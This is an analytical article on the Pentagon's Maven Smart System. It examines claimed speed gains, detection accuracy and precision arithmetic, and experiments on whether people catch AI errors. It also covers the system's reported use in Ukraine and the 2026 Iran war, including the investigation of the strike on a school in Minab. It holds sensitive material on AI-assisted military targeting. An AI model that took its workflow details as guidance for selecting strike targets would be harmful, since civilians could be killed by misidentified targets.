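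If 20 people can run the cell for an eight-hour shift, running it day and night during a war would take at least 60.

The biggest difference is that the 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who was trying to hide and with real civilians present. The corps had time to prepare, and its targets were either set out on a range or simulated.

It is still plausible that MSS saves a lot of staff. In Hendrix, Manson says that the people building MSS counted six points in their own decision cycle at which a human acted. In her 2023 and 2024 reporting, computers were replacing the human at three of these points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. A cell that hands over half of its steps needs fewer people. The public evidence for a hundredfold saving, a much stronger claim, is a couple of sentences in one study.

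### What the clocks left out

The published figures don't include error counts. We don't know how many decoys or harmless vehicles the soldiers nominated during Scarlet Dragon, how many nominations were rejected, or how many simulated civilians would have died. Probasco says the soldiers practice filtering the targets down to lawful ones, so the exercises include some checking, but an inflatable tank in an open field doesn't test that checking much.

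If an officer's error rate stays the same, approving targets faster produces more mistakes an hour. Suppose 5 percent of his approvals are wrong. At 30 approvals an hour he makes 1.5 mistakes, and at 80 he makes four. To make no more mistakes an hour than before, he would have to cut his error rate to below 2 percent while spending less than half as long on each target. MSS might help him do this by showing him better evidence, but measuring speed alone can't show whether it does.

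A fair test wouldn't be hard to design. Two teams of similar experience would get the same stream of objects, one team using MSS and the other the older tools. The stream would include decoys, outdated records and buildings with people in them. Observers would time both teams from the same event and record wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The corps would probably find the result useful even if MSS won easily.

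### Has anyone outside the program checked?

No independent body has published a test of this kind. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress on how major weapons and systems perform, but no public evaluation of MSS by that office is known.

The Pentagon's inspector general has examined the program twice, according to Probasco, but neither review tested targeting. A January 2022 report found that the Maven team had monitored its contracts successfully but should document its methods better. A second report, a year later, covered the cybersecurity of a network that the contractors used. The program also hired a contractor, MORSE, to test and evaluate the software continuously during development, but no timing results from that work are public.

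The closest thing to outside criticism is an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. It covered CJADC2, the wider plan that MSS is supposed to help deliver. According to CSIS, GAO found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the plan and wasn't tracking progress toward concrete goals. It also found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". GAO wasn't judging MSS itself, and its findings may be unfair to the 18th Airborne Corps, which seems to have learned quickly from its own exercises. But they suggest that lessons from Fort Bragg might not reach a headquarters in the Pacific.

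The military could probably settle many of these questions from records it already has. Manson told Hendrix that MSS tags every piece of data so people can later trace what happened. She also said the public can't judge whether the military vets its targets adequately unless the military discloses how long each decision takes and how many sources staff use to corroborate each target. For the exercises, at least, the military should be able to publish those two numbers without revealing much to an enemy, since the targets were only for practice.

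## How often are detections wrong, and do people catch the errors?

The most often quoted accuracy figures for Maven are 60 percent for the software and 84 percent for human analysts. Both date from early 2024, and no newer ones appear to be public. The military also hasn't published how many false detections MSS users notice and throw out, so the best evidence comes from experiments with other software.

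### Where the 60 and 84 percent come from

Both figures come from Manson's February 2024 article for Bloomberg, which drew on her visit to the 18th Airborne Corps. Other outlets repeated them, often with less detail. In *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the education company DeepLearning.AI presented them as the share of objects that Maven and the corps's analysts successfully identified in tests. Others usually quote Manson as writing that the object was a tank and that Maven's figure dropped below 30 percent in snow.

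Even if the task was spotting tanks, we'd need to know more to interpret the numbers. Maven may have had to find the tank in a picture of a whole valley, or only to identify a vehicle someone had already picked out. The analysts may have had ten seconds or ten minutes. Several companies were supplying models, so "Maven" could mean the best of them or an average. Still, people probably were better at this task at the time, because the corps had helped build the software and had little reason to make it look worse than its own analysts.

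Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives a higher figure for the first algorithm, about 80 percent accuracy a week into its combat trials in the Middle East, which began around the end of 2017. The difference probably reflects an easier task rather than a decline in the models by 2024. The first algorithm sorted people, vehicles and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a small drone, and it is much easier to tell a person from a vehicle than a tank from a truck.

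CSIS writes that "by all accounts" the performance of MSS has improved dramatically since then, but that remark follows a comparison of staff numbers, and CSIS gives no error rate. The vision models have very likely improved too, because the military has collected more images and civilian models have advanced quickly. The 60 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to today's models, but there is no public figure for them.

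### Snow, sea spray and inflatable tanks

Maven's training images came mostly from deserts, according to DeepLearning.AI. On sand, the launcher beside the farm would be a dark shape with a hard shadow. Snow covers part of the vehicle, softens the shadow and can make a plowed road the darkest thing in the picture. A model that has learned to rely on the shadow may miss the launcher or mark something else. Manson told GZERO Media that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another, and the trouble detecting Russian tanks in the snow in 2022 is the best-known case.

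The Pentagon has since wanted the same technology to work at sea. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven team collected a huge new set of images of Chinese vessels, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw video demonstrations of the algorithms identifying Chinese destroyers. But when engineers tried to put the algorithms on small unmanned boats, spray on the lens could make them lose a ship they were tracking. The boats' makers also preferred their own vision software, which Manson understands had less data behind it. A good demonstration is therefore weak evidence of what a particular boat would recognize in bad weather.

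Manson also heard the argument that errors matter less at sea, because a weapon that misses there hits water, while one that misses in a city hits civilians. This applies to weapons that miss, but not to misidentified targets, such as when the software labels a ferry as a destroyer and the weapon hits the ferry.

Unlike snow, decoys are designed to fool the viewer. The tank that the corps's software found in its 2020 live test was inflatable. "Tank" was the right label for the exercise, but acting on that label in a war would waste a missile. An enemy who finds a decoy that works can make hundreds of copies. Other sensors may help, since a real tank has a hot engine and a lot of metal, although decoy makers can add heaters and radar reflectors. No public figure shows how often Maven's models, or the analysts who check their detections, mistake decoys for real targets.

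### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

The numbers in this example are made up. A satellite photographs a region containing 100 launchers and 9,900 other objects that a model might mistake for launchers, such as trucks, tractors, sheds and water tanks. The model flags 60 of the launchers and misses 40. It also flags 1 percent of the other objects, or 99 false detections, so an analyst would see 159 yellow boxes.

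Recall is the share of real objects that the model flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real, here 60 out of 159, or about 38 percent. The model wrongly flags only one in 100 ordinary objects, but there are so many of them that most of its boxes are wrong.

Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 objects that the model handled correctly. It rightly flagged 60 and rightly ignored 9,801, so its accuracy is 98.6 percent. A model that never flagged anything would score 99 percent. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the first model as 98.6 percent accurate, while a tester could report that it found 60 percent of the targets and an analyst could object that only a little over a third of its boxes are right.

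Manson's 60 percent figure for how often Maven recognizes a tank sounds like recall, the share of real tanks that the system identifies. If so, it doesn't measure how often Maven mistakes other things for tanks. Neither does the 84 percent figure for human analysts, who might have found more tanks partly because they were quicker to call things tanks.

A model's precision also depends on how many launchers there are to find, as the table shows for the same model in three regions.

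| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Launchers flagged | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 87% |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 6% |

As strikes destroy launchers during a war, precision, the share of detections that are correct, tends to fall. An analyst who learned in the first week that most boxes were right could be looking mainly at farm machinery by the fifth, even with the same model. A test on a training range full of target vehicles would also make precision look far better than it would be in ordinary countryside.

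Raising the cutoff score for a box might reduce false detections from 99 to 20, but perhaps only 45 of the 100 launchers would still be boxed. Precision would rise to 69 percent and recall fall to 45 percent. Which setting is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a launcher or destroy a tractor, which is a question for a commander more than an engineer.

### How many false detections survive a review

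Analysts now review the 159 boxes. If they recognize every launcher but pass 10 percent of the 99 false detections, about 10 false detections remain, or about 30 if they pass 30 percent. The analysts may also reject some real launchers, and the last two rows of the table show the results if they reject a quarter of them.

| False detections wrongly passed | Launchers wrongly rejected | Launchers confirmed | False detections confirmed | Share of confirmed list that is wrong |
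|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 60 | 10 | 14% |
| 30% | None | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 10% | 25% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 30% | 25% | 45 | 30 | 40% |

The review helps, since more than 60 percent of the boxes were wrong before it. But when reviewers catch seven out of ten false detections, a third of the supposed launchers left on the list are still errors.

These are confirmed detections, not strikes, and other people look at a target before anyone attacks it. They catch more errors if they judge the evidence for themselves. If a second analyst also wrongly passes 30 percent, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first analyst's, 9 false detections remain instead of 30. If the second analyst sees that a colleague has already confirmed the launcher and therefore passes 80 percent, 24 remain. A lawyer or commander who reads the target's entry without studying the picture is probably closer to the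 second case.

The 40 launchers without a box never reach a reviewer. We can roughly estimate the effect from Manson's two figures if we treat both as recall and assume that people and software miss tanks independently. Analysts who examined everything themselves and also checked Maven's boxes would find about 94 of 100 tanks. Analysts who looked only at the boxes would find about 50, fewer than the 84 they would find without software.

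However, analysts can't examine everything. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up would take roughly 31,000 analysts. Software can therefore be useful even if it is worse than a person at recognizing a tank. If people had time for only a tenth of the pictures, they would find about 8 of the 100 tanks on their own, compared with 50 with Maven.

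The danger is that people forget about the other 50. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online national security magazine, calls this the triage trap, in which the workflow narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. With automation bias, by contrast, the commander can see the alternatives but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. The article blames institutions that prize speed and apparent certainty, so by its account better software alone wouldn't solve the problem.

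### Do soldiers follow bad advice from software?

The rates of 10 and 30 percent above are assumptions. Several experiments have measured how people respond when software gives them a wrong answer, though none used MSS.

The study that looks most like MSS is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its researchers built a replica of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment even when the machine deserves more trust. The aversion was strongest in scenarios with high collateral damage, and adding features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced it.

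This is good evidence, from people with military experience, against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a screen suggests. But people can reject more advice without catching more errors. An analyst who threw out half of our 159 boxes at random would remove about 50 false detections and 30 launchers, leaving a list just as unreliable as before. Explanations that make people accept more recommendations are useful only if they make people more likely to accept the correct ones. The participants also knew that nobody would die if they refused a strike or ordered one, and no commander was waiting for their answer.

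The best evidence on American soldiers comes from the officer academy at West Point, where Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) tested 236 cadets in May 2025. The cadets learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, partly hidden, under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

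Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Judging by the trial counts, both percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no bad advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rate for wrong advice only, adjusting for age, sex, AI background and practice scores, and got 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These rates fit our example better. Reviewers like the cadets would let about 8 of the 99 false detections through, and reviewers like the public about 18.

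Skill may explain part of the gap. The public scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, close to chance, while the cadets scored 77 percent. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice. Adjusting for practice scores should have removed some of this effect, and a clear difference remained.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). It hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right equally often in both conditions, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring description that had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. An MSS user who hears that a model has passed its tests may respond in the same way,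 even if the model was tested in a desert and is being used in snow.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups turned down correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than accept bad advice. This is probably an exaggeration. They counted a rejection whenever someone received correct advice and didn't change their answer, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right. Most cadets' first answers were right, so most of these "rejections" may have been agreement.

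Several differences suggest that MSS users would do worse than the cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an MSS analyst sees the yellow box and its label first. The cadets could also check the aircraft against a guide, and in the easier rounds they could see it clearly enough to match it, while an analyst may have only a few gray pixels. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". On the other hand, an experienced imagery analyst knows far more about launchers than a cadet could learn about aircraft in five practice rounds.

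The test also couldn't measure what people do when the software recommends nothing, which Kahn and colleagues list as a gap in their design. *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, uses the term "omission error" for cases where leaders fail to act because the system didn't recommend anything. In our example, these errors involve the 40 launchers without a box.

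### What the public does

The 702 members of the public came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that the people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most.

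If this pattern holds for soldiers, the rapid growth of MSS is a concern, because tens of thousands of new users may know just enough about AI to trust it too readily. However, AI background made no significant difference in the later comparison of cadets and young civilians, though that sample was much smaller and the analysis might have missed a curve of this kind. The survey also measured general knowledge of AI, whereas an MSS user could know little about AI but a lot about where one particular model goes wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel do identify aircraft with the help of a decision aid. That task is similar to confirming a label in MSS but far simpler than weighing a whole target file.

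*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much more alarming results. The researchers told participants that they were directing an armed drone and showed them pictures of children and the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one photograph again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants didn't know that the robot's responses were random.

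The first experiment had 135 participants, mostly students in a laboratory, and the second had 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first and from 65 to 41 percent in the second, the latter worse than random guessing. A talking humanoid and a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box had similar effects. The text box, the version most like a label on a screen, still changed people's minds 65 percent of the time.

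Participants were less willing to reverse a judgment that the people below were civilians than a judgment that they were enemies. They also kept their initial answers more often when those answers were correct.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble how the military identifies threats. It tested participants' memory of a symbol they could no longer see, whereas an MSS analyst can enlarge the picture, look at the radar image or ask a colleague. The experiment is realistic in one respect, though. Nobody told the participants whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. An MSS user may not find out whether an identification was right either, since a damage assessment needn't establish what the vehicle was.

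The gap between the cadets' 8 percent and the 58 to 67 percent for Holbrook's participants is too large to come from military training alone. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the cadet figure includes rounds in which the cadet had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI. I suspect the main reason for the gap is that the cadets could check the advice and Holbrook's participants couldn't. People who were less sure of their first answer were also more likely to defer to the robot. If being able to check the advice matters that much, MSS users probably catch most errors when the picture is sharp and very few when it is blurred, which is also when the model is most likely to be wrong.

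### Better displays don't always help

A redesigned screen may not help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Users of an existing display, which listed every step with summaries in between, missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. The studies did not involve targeting, but they bear directly on the language-model tools in MSS. They also show why users' praise for a screen is weak evidence that it helps them catch mistakes.

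Switching off a bad model may not remove its influence. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 civilian study, reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI adviser kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has spent a month confirming a flawed model's launcher detections may therefore keep misidentifying launchers in the same way after the model changes.

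### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Air-defense crews have worked with automated identification for decades, and two cases show them making opposite mistakes. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The display seems to have contributed, because the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to tell that the plane was climbing, and some of them reported that it was descending toward them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friend from foe, and partly to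 an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An order to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) therefore looks to training, design and procedures together. The lesson of the *Vincennes* for MSS is that people under stress need to see the right information without having to calculate it.

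### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Improving the models may reduce the number of errors that get through by less than we'd expect. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If better model training cut our 99 false detections to 20, but reviewers relaxed and passed half of them instead of a tenth, about 10 would get through, as before.

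The military could test whether analysts catch wrong detections by planting some. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun or knife to a passenger's bag to test whether the screener notices. MSS could similarly label a few cement mixers as launchers and record how many the analysts rejected on a quiet morning, at the end of a night shift and in the third week of a war. It could also leave some launchers unlabeled to test whether analysts still look outside the boxes. The software would have to withdraw each falsely labeled launcher as soon as an analyst confirmed it, before it reached the target board.

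## What is known of its use in combat?

American forces have used Maven in at least three conflicts since 2022. In Ukraine it helped find Russian equipment for Ukraine's army to attack, and in the 2026 war with Iran the Pentagon said it played a part in practically every American strike. Most of what the public knows comes from officials describing successes. The main exception is the strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, which Pentagon investigators, reporters and the United Nations have examined.

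### Ukraine, Iraq, Syria and the Red Sea

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent staff to Germany. According to Manson's reporting, they used Maven to locate Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine. The Americans could find a launcher, check its label and send the coordinate, but a Ukrainian commander decided whether to fire. This work therefore tested the early steps of the process in snow and over slow connections, but we can learn little from it about how Americans approve targets in MSS.

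In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Manson that computer vision had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2. She also said it had found rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, were attacking ships. DeepLearning.AI and other outlets repeated the account, but its only source is what Central Command told Manson.

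"Narrow down" could mean that the software found new targets, or that it helped shorten a list analysts had already drawn up. Moore also said that the software her command tried for recommending weapons and plans of attack often fell short. Two years later Stanley demonstrated a weapon recommender as a working part of MSS. Such software has presumably improved, but no public test shows by how much.

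### Venezuela

The evidence that MSS was used in Venezuela is weaker. CSIS cites reporting that the military used the language model Claude through "an unspecified Palantir system" in the capture of President Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. That system could have been MSS, but Palantir sells the military other software too.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article, Albergotti (2026) says military AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, and gives Maduro as an example. Finding one man who may change houses every night is a different problem from working through a list of buildings, so even if MSS did help, the Venezuelan case wouldn't show how well its target board works.

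### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and in the first 24 hours the United States struck more than 1,000 targets. CSIS writes that MSS helped, and that the total was ten times what the military could do before it had the software. It gives no source for the comparison, but may be relying on Manson's report of a similar rise in the number of targets processed each day. Processing a target isn't the same as attacking it, and the number of attacks also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which took place before MSS existed, opened with hundreds of air strikes in a day.

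The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association. Command and control accounted for over 2,000 of them, air defenses for 1,500 and industry for 1,450. The first day's count was roughly three times the average of about 340 a day.

Stanley said MSS helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. This matches the White House total, so he was crediting the software with a part in practically every strike the White House counted. "Helped" must be meant very broadly. It might include showing a target on the map or passing its coordinates to a ship, but it can't mean that AI found 13,000 targets.

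According to Common Dreams, the military has publicly confirmed only that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, according to Air Force Times. The Decoder, a news site about AI, writes that the language model in MSS suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Generating a coordinate may not involve choosing the target. A headquarters that has been on a target list for 20 years still needs an exact point to aim at, and software can supply one. Air Force Times also reports that the language model drafts a legal justification for each strike, but it gives no source for this claim.

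### How many targets came from files prepared before the war?

Nobody has published a count of how many targets came from prepared files and how many were new, so it is hard to tell from the strike rate how long people spent reviewing each one. If 900 of the 1,000 targets came from prepared files, staff had to find and approve only 100 during the day, or about one every 14 minutes. If 500 were new, they had to find and approve about one every three minutes.

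Most of the first day's targets were probably prepared in advance. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that Central Command maintains a list of targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers review. Many of the places the White House counted, such as factories and headquarters, don't move, so staff could have prepared files on them long before. A large air-defense radar may also stay in place for years, but a missile launcher can be moved overnight.

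Before the opening attack, planners also fed potential targets into Maven and got back a recommended list for the first day, according to officials quoted by Bloomberg in an article that the Los Angeles Times republished as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, including checking how each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

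Most of the time saved here came from sorting targets, which software can do quickly without anyone spending less time judging each building. But a prepared target file may be out of date, so someone has to check it again. Albergotti's sources say people would normally have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack.

The number of people who reviewed the targets isn't public. If, for example, ten people reviewed 1,000 targets over two 12-hour days, they would have about 14 minutes for each, long enough to compare an old satellite picture with a new one. Three people would have a little over four minutes. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalizing targets.

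### The strike on the school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds, according to officials who had been directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke anonymously.

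Reporters from the investigative outlet Drop Site News spoke to teachers, parents and first responders. One of the reporters, Jeremy Scahill, described their accounts in a radio interview, transcribed as WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A preschool teacher told her pupils to get under their desks after the first explosion shattered the windows. A second explosion soon followed, and concrete began to fall. When she led the five- and six-year-olds outside, the main school building was in flames.

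Other accounts give different timings for the strikes. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported air strikes about 40 minutes apart. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a munitions specialist who studied images for Reuters, thought several simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes had hit the school and the base. Some of the discrepancy may come from confusing explosions at the school with others at the base. The timing matters because 40 minutes might have given someone time to see the result of the first strike and call off the second.

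### How many people died?

Drop Site counted at least 156 dead in the school strike, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian authorities reported at least 168, a figure The National (2026) called unverified in March. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gave at least 175.

The counts may differ partly because some include parents and rescuers and others include only people who died on the spot. Fox News quoted the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand, who said in March that only sources connected with the Iranian government had confirmed any number, and that the new graves in satellite pictures didn't match the claims. Drop Site has since interviewed witnesses, providing a source outside the government. The US government had not confirmed a toll when Fox published its report.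 Every later count puts the dead above 150, most of them children.

### Why a school was on the target list

The school's land was once inside the IRGC compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images suggests that work on the school's own walls and entrances was complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website, and online maps labeled it as a school.

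Central Command nevertheless drew up coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gathers and keeps military intelligence for the Pentagon. The New York Times and CNN reported this in March, citing people briefed on the preliminary investigation. The Times added that investigators didn't yet fully understand how the data had reached Central Command or why nobody had verified it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg later agreed that outdated intelligence was a problem and said the site was still classified as an IRGC facility.

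Several people could have caught the mistake. The table lists the reported chances to do so. Two come from a July 13 letter in which a group of senators relied on press reports (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

| Chance to catch the mistake | What reportedly happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst noticed changes at the site by 2019 | The note went into a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Officials, in the Los Angeles Times |
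| Analysts reviewed the site several more times | Nobody updated the database | Senators, citing press reports |
| Warnings said the intelligence was dated | Staff ignored them for "expediency" | Senators, citing press reports |
| Reviewers went over the targets shortly before the attack | It's unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images | Former officials, in Albergotti |
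| Civilian-harm specialists could have reviewed the site | None of them did | Officials, in the Los Angeles Times |
| MSS might have flagged stale data | Some staff expected this, but the site stayed on the list | Officials, in the Los Angeles Times |

The third and last rows are hard to reconcile. If MSS had displayed warnings that the file was old, it would already have found the problem that Central Command staff were relying on it to find. The warnings may have been in another system, or only some of the staff may have seen them. The senators' phrase "in the system" doesn't specify which system. Which explanation is right greatly affects how much blame the design of MSS deserves, and probably only the full investigation will settle it.

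The civilian-harm specialists weren't involved, at least partly because Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's teams for this work by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that commanders had also decided not to include the group in planning. A review by the team had become routine in recent years, though it wasn't mandatory. The officials didn't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, but mapping the civilians around a target is part of the specialists' job.

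### Were people, data or AI to blame?

In the first days, critics suspected AI. Albergotti reported on March 18 that human analysts were to blame because they had missed changes in the satellite images or failed to add the school to the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may well be true of software told to search, but it doesn't follow that the software in use that day was doing so.

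Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also thought it was almost certainly a strike on coordinates someone had supplied. He had no inside knowledge, but told Air Force Times that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an analysis that likewise blames old data and the wider kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and finds that a chatbot played no decisive role.

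Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a different role for AI in the disaster. They said some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in MSS and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

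These accounts are compatible. An analyst could have failed to update a record, a reviewer could have assumed that the software had checked it, and the software could have had no such check. Albergotti's headline is therefore too strong, as is any claim that AI picked out a school. If the database account is right, the error was in a stored record. We have no evidence that a computer-vision model labeled an image of the school as a naval base.

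Unlike our launcher, the school was already in the database, under the wrong description, so nobody needed to draw a yellow box around it. A better vision model wouldn't have helped unless someone had used one to compare new images of the school with old ones. The 60 percent accuracy figure that Air Force Times mentions in its article on Minab measures how well Maven recognized objects in pictures, so it has no clear bearing on the strike.

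MSS may still have made the old record more dangerous. IRGC naval forces were high on Central Command's list of priorities, and the school's file described it as one of their facilities. Any software that compares a target's type with the commander's priorities would have moved the school up the list, whether or not the label was correct. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. We don't know how much the software's ranking contributed, since a planner with a paper list and the same priorities might have chosen it too.

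A similar mistake happened in 1999, long before MSS existed, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the databases that should have protected it failed to show its new address. Old records can lead to a deadly strike without any AI, but a tool that cuts list preparation from hours to minutes gives people fewer chances to open the file and question the soccer pitch. Whether that happened at Minab depends on how staff used the time they saved, which none of the accounts describe.

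Palantir has since added software to MSS that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. This software may be the AI agents that Sankar mentioned in October. The change is sensible and suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had promised one before the strike. Neither the number of anomalies the software caught nor the number of bad records it missed is public.

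### What Congress asked and how the Pentagon replied

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on March 2 that the United States would not deliberately attack a school, and Hegseth confirmed two days later that the Pentagon was investigating. President Trump blamed Iran. By March 6, investigators thought American forces were likely responsible, according to Stewart and Ali, and on March 11 several news organizations reported that a preliminary inquiry had reached that conclusion.

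That same day, 46 Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen among others, demanded a full investigation and publication of its findings (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren, Van Hollen Lead 40+ Dem Senators to Press DoD*, 2026). In their letter, they asked about the intended target, the weapons, and the level of command that authorized the strike (Office of Senator Peters, 2026). They wanted answers by March 18.

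More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on March 12, in a letter led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow. They asked whether the military had used MSS to identify the school as a target. If so, they asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" They also asked at what point people review AI output, and whether the department would investigate the strike as a possible war crime. Air Force Times reported later that month that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation.

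Confirmation that MSS identified the target would be less informative than it sounds. If planners fed an old record into the software and it came back on a list, someone could truthfully say that MSS had identified the target or that it hadn't. It would be more useful to know who last opened the file, which pictures they looked at, how long they spent and what the screen showed them. Investigators should be able to learn at least some of this from the tags that MSS attaches to its data.

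Hegseth announced a formal command investigation on March 13. He said a general from outside Central Command would lead it and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. On June 19, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported that senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the result.

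In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On July 14 Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

The only official body to have published findings is the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran. On September 17 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covered the strike in Minab and one the same day in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets killed 22 people. The mission found that American forces hadn't taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military site, and it described this as worse than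 negligence. Its report isn't binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

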